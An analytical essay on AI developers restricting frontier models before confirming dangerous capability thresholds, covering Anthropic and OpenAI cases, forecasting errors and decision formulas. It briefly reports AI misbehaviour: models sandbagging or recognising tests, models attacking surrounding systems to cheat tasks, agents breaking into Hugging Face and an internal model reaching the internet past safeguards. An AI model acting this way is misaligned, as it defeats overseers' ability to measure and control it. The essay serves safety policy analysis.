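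The company has since loosened these safeguards. In August it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In September it left a wider safety margin for cyber tasks on Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports these figures and the company's assurance that the safeguards remained as robust as before.

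Anthropic also widened access to the less restricted version. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic eased all these limits while the models were becoming more capable because it had grown more confident in its classifiers and its ways of vetting users, not because it had discovered that the early models were harmless.

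### Astra, 2026

Astra is the clearest case, because OpenAI had a written threshold, acted before declaring it crossed, and then published a finding on the same model. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them, including attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's makers (zero-days). It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

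After announcing on August 7 that it could not rule this out, OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights. The company also began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including during training. OpenAI reported on August 18 that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company moved safety work first. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

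At that point OpenAI had strong results from preliminary tests, but did not know whether they would carry over to well-protected systems. Astra scored 100% on one of these tests, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

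The expert assessments provided more direct evidence. Astra chained attacks on a hardened browser so that opening a file led to commands running on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI declared the model Critical on September 1, which was 25 days after its first announcement.

This is good evidence that Astra could do something few people can do, but it is less clear that the model fully meets the definition. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems and to work without human intervention. The expert results OpenAI's post described came from one browser and one operating system, and the company did not explain how far the experts had steered the model. OpenAI seems to have judged that a model able to break two such hard targets could break many others, which the tests did not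 settle. That inference is reasonable and, given the consequences of missing a crossed threshold, probably the right one to act on.

By the time of the declaration, OpenAI was already relaxing its restrictions on development because it considered the safeguards good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the declaration but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

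This restriction was separate from a two-week training pause the same summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to that incident, as OpenAI did in September. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI's August 18 post mentioned both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. Astra took no part in the break-in, though the pause covered some of its training. OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28, four days before the declaration. The two-week pause was a response to harm that had already happened, so it is little evidence of whether predictions are worth acting on.

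### Anthropic's delays in late 2026

On November 30 Amodei described three further restrictions at Anthropic. The company had paused the general release of some new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. It had limited the internal use of one model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. It had also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

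Press reports partly conflated these. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the six-week delay applied to a release. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, say it applied to pretraining. Pretraining is more likely, because Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 already mentioned a delay of more than a month to pretraining, according to Tech Trenches.

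Amodei called the pretraining delay proactive and denied that a security incident had prompted it. OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, came after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic planned to use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protected the weights. The model had not been trained yet, so there was nothing to test, and the decision can only have rested on expectations. The two restrictions on existing models were instead based on Anthropic's finding that its safeguards or monitoring were inadequate, which it could establish without knowing exactly how dangerous the models were.

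None of the three had ended by November 30. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so the pause on releases evidently does not cover every new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents the company's steps as a voluntary start on the rules he wants in law, including speed limits on AI that improves AI.

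### The outcomes together

In the table, "confirmed" means the developer later declared that the same model had crossed the threshold. "Left standing" means no published finding on that model ever settled the precaution or warning.

| Case | Ground for acting | Main restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Forecast of misuse, no threshold | Larger versions withheld | Lifted in November 2019 |
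| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Warning | None on the preview; faster work on safeguards | Left standing |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Forecast, then failure to rule out | Classifiers and weight security | Left standing; similar ability found in a 2026 model |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Forecast, then precautionary rating | Safeguards for the High level | Left standing |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Precautionary rating | Safeguards for the High level | Left standing; a later model assessed at High |
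| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Judgment about misuse, apparently no threshold | Selected organisations only | Eased from June 2026 |
| Astra, August 2026 | Failure to rule out | Development slowed, insecure work paused | Confirmed on September 1, 2026 |
| Anthropic's newest models, autumn 2026 | Inadequate safeguards; expectations about the next model | Some releases, internal use and pretraining delayed | Still in force on November 30, 2026 |

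Astra is the only one of these models whose developer was at first unsure whether it crossed a threshold and later reached a conclusion. One confirmation is very weak evidence of how often such restrictions are justified. Even if half of them were false alarms, a single settled case would have a 50% chance of being a confirmation.

The settled cases are also likely to overrepresent models confirmed to be above the threshold. Testers could show that Astra was above it by watching it break into a hardened browser, but no single test could have shown that it was below. A harmless model will therefore tend to stay in the unsettled group, where it looks the same as a dangerous one that nobody has finished testing. The table contains no admitted false alarms, but this is weak evidence that there were none.

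Almost everything in the table also comes from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Most of the other cases lack that legal check.

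There may be many more cases than these. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who say both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Employees' fears are not test results, and some of these models may be the ones Amodei had in mind. Still, public records never capture the models a company quietly withholds, or those it releases after too little testing to notice that they crossed a risk threshold.

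The record shows more about what is practicable than about how often developers restrict harmless models. Anthropic assessed two models at the same time and restricted only one. It also had safeguards ready for Opus 4 because it had started work on them after the previous model. OpenAI went from doubt to a finding in less than a month, when it had strong reasons to hurry and a model whose abilities testers could demonstrate. Someone would have to keep testing a model after its successor had replaced it to learn how often restricted models are harmless, and a developer has no commercial reason to pay for that.

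## How well a crossing can be predicted or confirmed

A developer deciding whether to restrict a model usually has to rely on forecasts, some made before the model existed, and on tests that take days or weeks, rather than on a finished study of what the model can do. Better evidence may come months later. How much to trust each kind of evidence depends on how often it has been wrong and in which direction.

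### Forecasts from trends

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures a model's cyber ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend implied, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

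If a dangerous ability corresponds to tasks eight times as long as the best current model can manage, it is three doublings away. Developers would then have 24 months to prepare on the November estimate and 14 months on the February estimate. They would have fewer than 14 if the next two models marked a new trend.

The February estimate changed little when any single model was left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range shows how well the curve fits past models, but the rate can still change. AISI does not offer the curve as a prediction, and it says the evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. Its test suite also had too few hard tasks to measure precisely how far Mythos Preview had exceeded the trend. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time.

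*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on a single scale, also warns that its extrapolation may not hold if growth in training compute slows or something new starts to drive progress. The second change had probably just happened, because every model that advanced the frontier on the paper's scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step before answering.

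Experts have also underestimated AI progress, at least on tests. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test was small, though. According to a reader's comment under the post, it had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

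Most participants in an earlier survey wrongly predicted a result that bears more directly on capability thresholds. They thought no model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

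The institute also asked 77 superforecasters and specialists how much AI would help novices in a real laboratory, and this time the forecasts were too high. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish a set of core tasks, but 5.2% did. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 16%.

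Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. This pattern comes from only a few questions, but it matters because biological thresholds usually describe help in the real world. Someone who responds to the first error by expecting every danger sooner may overestimate laboratory help even more.

### Forecasts from smaller and earlier models

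A developer can also train small models and extrapolate to a large one. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicted the scores of larger models this way with an average error of 4 percentage points, and below 2 points on four of the tasks. This accuracy would be enough for most decisions about restrictions if it held for dangerous abilities.

Forecasting a model's abilities from scaling trends often fails even for ordinary abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 common language tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, varied too much to show a clear pattern or showed no trend. Some tasks that scaled predictably in one laboratory's setup did not in another's. Nobody has made the same count for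 dangerous abilities, so a developer would have to show that scores on its particular test scale smoothly before relying on the forecast.

Outsiders usually don't know how much compute went into a model, so they have to work from public information. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) estimated a future model's general ability from its release date, then used that estimate to predict its score on a particular test. The paper tested methods of this kind on 38 past models, using only earlier models to predict later ones, and the two best had a typical error of 8 to 10 points at the frontier. It then forecast that by January 2026 models would solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, with simple software around them, and 66% with the best available software.

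The tools a model is given can affect its score far more than the forecasting error does. On a test of software repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues used and 62% with the best public ones, a gap about three times the typical error of their forecasts. To predict a crossing, a forecaster therefore has to estimate both how good the next model will be and how hard people will work to draw out its abilities.

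Some researchers have tried to forecast dangerous abilities directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a method that Snell and colleagues published in 2024. They trained small models further on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used the results to predict whether the ability would emerge without that training in models with up to four times the compute. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so such a forecast could perhaps cover the interval between assessments, but it would not show how strong the ability would be. The review also cites statistical forecasts by Jones and colleagues of rare harmful behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

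A developer might also look for warning signs inside a model during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, and looked for an internal circuit that forms before a model learns to continue a repeated pattern. In the median run, the circuit formed 975 training steps before the ability appeared, a gap of about 15% of the training. The models gained the ability in almost exactly the order in which they formed the circuit.

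Howe then looked for cases where his method fails. He built an artificial language in which the circuit is useful for another purpose, and trained ten models that could not acquire the ability. The circuit formed in all ten, so every alarm was false. When he also required an early sign in the models' behaviour before raising an alarm, the false alarms disappeared. These results come from tiny models and one simple ability that researchers already understood. Safety frameworks deal with much broader abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, and it is unclear which circuit a developer would look for.

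### Errors in the tests

Once a model exists, testers can examine it directly, but they can easily underestimate its abilities. In one set of cyber tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When another team gave the same model better software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to show how much ability testers can miss when their elicitation is weak.

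AISI accepts some of this error on purpose. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task so that it can compare results over time. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks recent models would probably improve with more. The capped scores are useful for tracking a trend, but a developer that used them to argue that a model was below a threshold would be relying on scores that AISI says understate the model's abilities.

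A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, testers can try to train it to show its full ability, but they need examples of good performance to do so. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no such examples for a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, fear that testers may have little or no time to detect an ability before models learn to conceal it.

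Testers can reduce the error from weak elicitation by doing more work. This may help less with evaluation awareness, because a model's skill at recognising a test probably grows along with the abilities the test is meant to find. If so, tests would be least accurate for the most dangerous models. However, both papers argue this mainly from what a capable model could do, and neither measures how much ability a model has hidden in a real test.

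Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. Besides memorised answers, which OpenAI guarded against with Astra, the usual cause is a test that is easier than the task in the threshold. In AISI's two simulated network attacks, for example, the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. These results are weak evidence about a threshold that refers to well-protected targets.

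### Whether a test can show that an ability is absent

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that breaks into a test system can break into similar systems, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing cannot remove this doubt, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached a model's limit. The model may also do better later if someone trains it further, writes better software for it, or gives it a prompt containing material from which it learns a missing skill.

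Collman and colleagues accuse several developers of treating a model's evaluation score as an upper bound on its capability. They reviewed five safety frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and concluded that none adequately allowed for missed crossings. The criticism seems less fair to OpenAI's current framework, which treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

To assess the risk of misuse, testers need to know only what an attacker could get out of the model, which may be much less than its full potential. Testers can use a version without safety training and train it further on dangerous tasks, neither of which an ordinary attacker can do. If skilled testers with these advantages fail to get useful help, an amateur probably will too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle.

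The reply holds only if the developer keeps the weights secure, since an attacker who has them loses most of the disadvantage, and if testers have thought of the routes to harm that an attacker would use. Testers may be no match for a state with large resources and secret expertise, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet these conditions even for lesser attackers. The reply also doesn't cover a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

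Certainty that an ability is absent is more than most decisions need, though. A failed test can still make a crossing less likely, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a way to think about how much. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and assign the tests a sensitivity at each level. If the sensitivity is the same at every level, their formula for the chance of missing a crossing becomes:

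chance of a miss = e^(−sensitivity × distance above the threshold)

If the sensitivity were 0.2 per point, an invented figure, the tests would miss a model 5 points above the threshold 37% of the time and a model 15 points above it 5% of the time. They would almost always miss a model that had only just crossed. Clean results are therefore good evidence that a model is not far above the threshold, but poor evidence that it is not slightly above it. The formula assumes that tests never credit a model with an ability it lacks, so it does not cover false alarms.

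### Why confirmation is slow

OpenAI confirmed Astra's cyber abilities within weeks, but biological thresholds usually concern what people can do with a model's help, which takes much longer to find out.

The trial that the forecasters misjudged shows the work needed to check whether a crossing has happened. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,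 without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and so did five with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers recorded. They struggled to assemble DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences.

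Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The trial does not rule out that these models gave novices real help. The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also received just four hours of training in using AI, and more practised users might have gained more. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the steps separately, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice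 could complete the whole process alone.

Claude Opus 4 was among the models participants could use, so this study is the closest thing to a public check on the safeguards Anthropic gave it in May 2025. The result is only weak evidence that the model was below the threshold, because participants could switch freely between companies' models. Even a precise estimate might not have settled the question, because Anthropic's threshold referred to "significantly" helping people with basic training, without giving a number, and Hong and colleagues note that experts do not agree on how much uplift is meaningful.

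OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was running, and the researchers added both. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then the models were old.

Six days later, Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. The company found that this uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

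If a slow trial shows that an old model gives novices dangerous help, the result remains useful because a better model very probably gives such help too. A result showing no such help becomes weaker evidence with each new model. Slow trials can therefore confirm that models have crossed a threshold, but they can seldom provide reassurance about the model on sale when the results are published.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using old trials to estimate how changes in public test scores translate into changes in uplift, and then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. A prediction would take days, whereas a trial takes months. But researchers would first need several trials with models of different ability to estimate the relationship. The Hong trial also suggests that the relationship may be weak, since models that outperformed experts on biology tests made little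 measurable difference to whether novices completed the core tasks.

### How much one alarm should count

A decision-maker may have only a single positive test before better evidence arrives. How much that result means depends on how many models have crossed the threshold and on the test's accuracy.

Suppose 10 of 100 models have crossed the threshold, and a test catches 90% of crossings but wrongly flags 20% of the other models. The test would flag 9 models that have crossed and 18 that have not. Only one in three flagged models would have crossed, so a developer told that the test was "90% accurate" would be wrong to assume that a flagged model had almost certainly crossed.

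The same calculation works for a single model if one uses odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of crossings caught ÷ share of other models flagged)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9, and an alarm multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, which gives 1 to 2. A clean result is more informative in this example. Only one of the 73 models that the test clears has crossed, so the probability of a crossing falls from 10% to about 1.4%. This low figure depends on good elicitation. If weak elicitation meant that the test caught only half of the crossings, 5 of the 77 models it cleared would have crossed, or about 6.5%.

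The developer could add a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The developer could then either act only when both tests flag a model or act whenever at least one does. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Crossed models flagged | Other models flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Crossings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
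| One test | 9 | 18 | 33% | 1 |
| Both tests must flag | 8.1 | 3.6 | 69% | 1.9 |
| Either test is enough | 9.9 | 32.4 | 23% | 0.1 |

Requiring both tests to indicate a crossing removes four-fifths of the false alarms but almost doubles the number of missed crossings. Requiring only one nearly eliminates missed crossings but flags more than a third of the harmless models. Which rule is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

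The improvement also depends on the tests being independent. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at one in three. If it wrongly flags half of the 18 harmless models that the first test flagged, the share rises only to 47%. Two sets of biology questions are likely to share mistakes, because a model can do well on both and still be of little use in a laboratory. A question set and a trial with novices would probably share fewer. Howe similarly got rid of his false alarms by combining an internal sign with a behavioural one.

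The chance that an alarm is right depends partly on how likely a crossing was before the test, and that estimate comes from forecasts. If only 1 model in 100 had crossed, about 4% of the first test's alarms would be right. If half had crossed, 82% would be. Two people who agree about a test and its result can therefore still disagree about whether the model has crossed, if one expected a crossing this year and the other did not. Neither can be very sure of their starting estimate, because forecasts have missed widely in both directions.

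The accuracy of real tests is even harder to establish. Researchers need models known to have crossed, of which there are very few, to measure how many crossings a test detects, and models known not to have crossed to measure false alarms. Howe produced models of the second kind by training them so that they could not acquire the ability. A developer might try something similar by leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data, though this would be expensive at full scale. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they will fail to detect a dangerous ability, but none of the five frameworks they reviewed provided for estimating any probabilities.

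## The argument for acting on predicted risk, premise by premise

Forecasts and tests can seldom settle quickly whether a model has crossed a threshold, so anyone who wants to restrict the model before a declaration has to justify acting on a probability. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Without restrictions, a model that has crossed a capability threshold could do severe harm, some of it irreversible.
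2. A developer declares a threshold crossed only after the model has crossed it.
3. Safeguards take time to build.
4. Some restrictions prevent much of the harm and cost far less than the harm would.

The conclusion is that a developer or regulator should restrict a model once there is a credible probability that it has crossed the threshold. The required probability depends on the size of the harm and the downsides of the restriction.

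### What a model over the threshold could do

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Such a model would greatly increase the number of people able to make these weapons. Deaths from an attack are irreversible, and nobody can recall model weights that have been published or stolen.

But an ability does not always lead to harm. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the core laboratory tasks. If the obstacle is practical skill or access to materials, a model could cross a threshold for giving expert advice and add very little risk. Karnofsky himself treats the danger as a hypothesis, and suggests that trials in which a human expert plays the part of the model could help test it.

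Harm that is uncertain should usually still count for something. Someone who thinks crossing the threshold has a one-in-five chance of leading to the feared harm should count a fifth of that harm. This weakens the case for burdensome restrictions but may leave the case for light ones intact. The objection is also weaker for cyberattacks than for biology, because a model that can break into well-protected systems doesn't need a laboratory.

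### Whether a declaration comes too late

OpenAI declared Astra Critical because its tests found abilities the model already had, so the declaration came after the abilities did. With older technologies, the delay has been longer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time researchers had established that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

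However, a developer can avoid the delay by declaring early. Anthropic declared its threshold for AI research met because of what it expected from future models. If every developer did this, restrictions before a declaration would be unnecessary, but declaring on a forecast is also acting on predicted risk and needs the same justification. Early declarations may still be better than informal precautions, because outsiders can hold the developer to a published rule.

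A harder objection to answer is that a late declaration matters only if the model can do harm in the meantime. If a model crosses a threshold during training and the developer declares this before release, the public never had access to the dangerous version. Declaring before release is often early enough for thresholds that concern help with weapons. The premise is most convincing for models that are already on sale and for dangers inside the company, such as stolen weights or agents that escape from a test. Collman and colleagues criticise Anthropic's 2025 policy on this point because it set standards for deployment and security but none for training.

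### Whether slow safeguards justify a restriction

If safeguards take two years to build, as Clymer and colleagues estimate for most safety practices, a developer that waits for a threshold to be declared will start too late. This is a reason to build safeguards early, but a developer can do that without restricting anyone, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that finishes in time can switch the safeguards on when it needs them, and its customers lose no capabilities before then.

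This objection is largely right, because preparation is better than restriction when a developer can finish the safeguards in time. But developers often cannot be sure they will. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open problem that nobody could promise to solve by a given date. In November 2026 Anthropic was still holding back some models because its classifiers were not good enough for them. A developer whose safeguards are not ready can only restrict the model or accept the risk.

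Preparing for a pause also means preparing financially. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic once promised in its policy to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and that a later version dropped the promise. A pause costs more for a company that hasn't planned for it, which gives the company a stronger motive to doubt evidence that it needs one.

### Whether cheap restrictions exist

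The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 blocked a narrow range of information about weapons and left most users unaffected. Precautions in other fields have often been mild too. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel looked at cases that critics had called excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that governments had often imposed no regulation, and that most of the regulations they did impose were limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

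The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that people underestimate the downsides of precautions. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Precautions can also create new dangers. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water companies, and that their customers might then dig private wells with even more arsenic. Similarly, users blocked by one AI company may move to a less guarded model, in which case the restriction prevents less harm than it appears to.

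The premise only requires that some restrictions impose little burden, and a filter on instructions for making weapons probably does. But supporters of a restriction have to show this for their own proposal, because the small burden of a filter is not evidence about the burden of delaying a training run.

### How probable a crossing has to be

Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and L the harm such a model would do each month if nobody restricted it. A restriction prevents a fraction e of that harm. It also causes losses of C a month, measured in the same units as the harm, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold.

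expected monthly loss without the restriction = pL

expected monthly loss with the restriction = p(1 − e)L + C

The restriction is worthwhile when the second figure is lower than the first, which is when peL is greater than C. Dividing by eL gives the rule:

restrict when p > C/(eL)

Suppose that C is 1, L is 50 and e is 0.6. If the model has crossed the threshold, the restriction prevents 30 units of harm a month, so the developer should restrict the model when the probability that it has crossed is above 1/30, or 3.3%. Now suppose that C left out the benefits users lose, and that including them raises it to 6. The break-even probability rises to 6/30, or 20%. Two people who both think there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed can therefore disagree about restricting it because only one of them counts the lost benefits.

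These inputs are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. With C at 1, the break-even probability is 33% if L is 5 and about 0.3% if L is 500. If the restriction prevents only a tenth of the harm, the break-even probability is 20% even at the low value of C. At the high value it is 120%, so the restriction would not be worthwhile even if the model had certainly crossed the threshold.

L is probably the hardest input to measure. Collman and colleagues observe that most human projects have bounded results, since even the worst bridge collapse will not kill a billion people. For frontier AI, they argue, nobody knows the bounds. Estimates of p rest on forecasts that have erred in both directions and on tests of unknown accuracy. Testers can measure how often a filter stops the attacks they try, but e also depends on new jailbreaks and on how many blocked users go elsewhere. C is somewhat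 easier to measure because a developer can count blocked requests and months of delay, but the developer cannot observe what people would have discovered or repaired with the model.

Collman and colleagues want developers to state numbers anyway and revise them as they learn more. They point to NASA, which often publishes its estimated chances of catastrophic failure along with the levels at which it would halt. Koessler and colleagues would use estimates of AI risk as one consideration among several, not as the sole basis of a strict rule. They seem right about strict rules, since a tenfold error in L can reverse the decision, but a rough number can still help people see what they disagree about.

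A developer can apply the rule without a precise estimate of L by calculating how large L must be for the restriction to be worthwhile. If p is 10%, e is 0.6 and C is 1, L must be greater than about 17. The developer then only has to judge whether the monthly harm would be at least 17 times the monthly cost of the restriction. It very probably would be for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but it might not be for one that writes better spam.

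The rule also treats a small chance of a large loss as no worse than losing the average amount for certain, but many people consider it worse. In one of Sunstein's examples, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is slightly smaller. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two grounds for this kind of caution. People may be averse to risk and give worse outcomes extra weight. Or they may be unable to assign exact probabilities, and so decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable.

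If estimates of the probability of a crossing range from 1% to 10%, a cautious developer might use 10%, which is enough to justify the restriction if the loss from restricting is 1. But that loss is also uncertain, and a developer that assumed the worst about it too would use 6 and need a probability of 20%. Pessimism therefore favours restriction only if the developer is more pessimistic about the model than about the restriction.

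### Which state to wait in

A developer that is unsure can always run more tests, and usually should. It still has to decide whether to restrict capabilities before or after testing.

The table uses the earlier example of 100 models, in which the test flags 9 of the 10 that have crossed the threshold and 18 of the other 90. It shows the harm prevented each month minus the cost of the restrictions, again with L at 50 and e at 0.6.

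| Policy | Restriction costs 1 | Restriction costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict no models | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict all models | 200 | −300 |
| Restrict only flagged models | 243 | 108 |

Whether the loss from a restriction is 1 or 6, it is best to restrict only the models that the test flags. Compared with the best policy without a test, this gains 43 units a month when the loss is 1 and 108 when it is 6. The loss also determines what the developer should do until the results arrive. If it is 1, the developer should restrict all the models and lift the restriction on those that pass. If it is 6, the developer should leave them all available and restrict those that fail.

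This comparison assumes that the developer can take a model back. Suppose instead that release means publishing the weights, that a reliable test takes 3 months, and that a dangerous model would do harm for 36 months. If the model turns out to be harmless, restricting it first has cost 3 months of C. If it has crossed the threshold, the developer keeps the restriction and gains eL − C in each of the 36 months. Restricting first is better when:

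p × (eL − C) × 36 > (1 − p) × C × 3

If a developer cannot withdraw a model later, the break-even probability for restricting it before testing falls from 3.3% to about 0.3% for the less burdensome restriction, and from 20% to about 2% for the more burdensome one. A developer that thinks there is a 10% chance of the model crossing the risk threshold should therefore test before applying the more burdensome restriction if it can withdraw the model later, but should restrict first if it cannot.

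Economists call the extra value of a reversible choice its option value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Arrow and Fisher and illustrates it with a rainforest. People can leave the forest standing and still cut it down later, but they cannot restore it once they have cut it down. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) therefore advises regulators who know little about an irreversible harm to buy an "option" to prevent it later.

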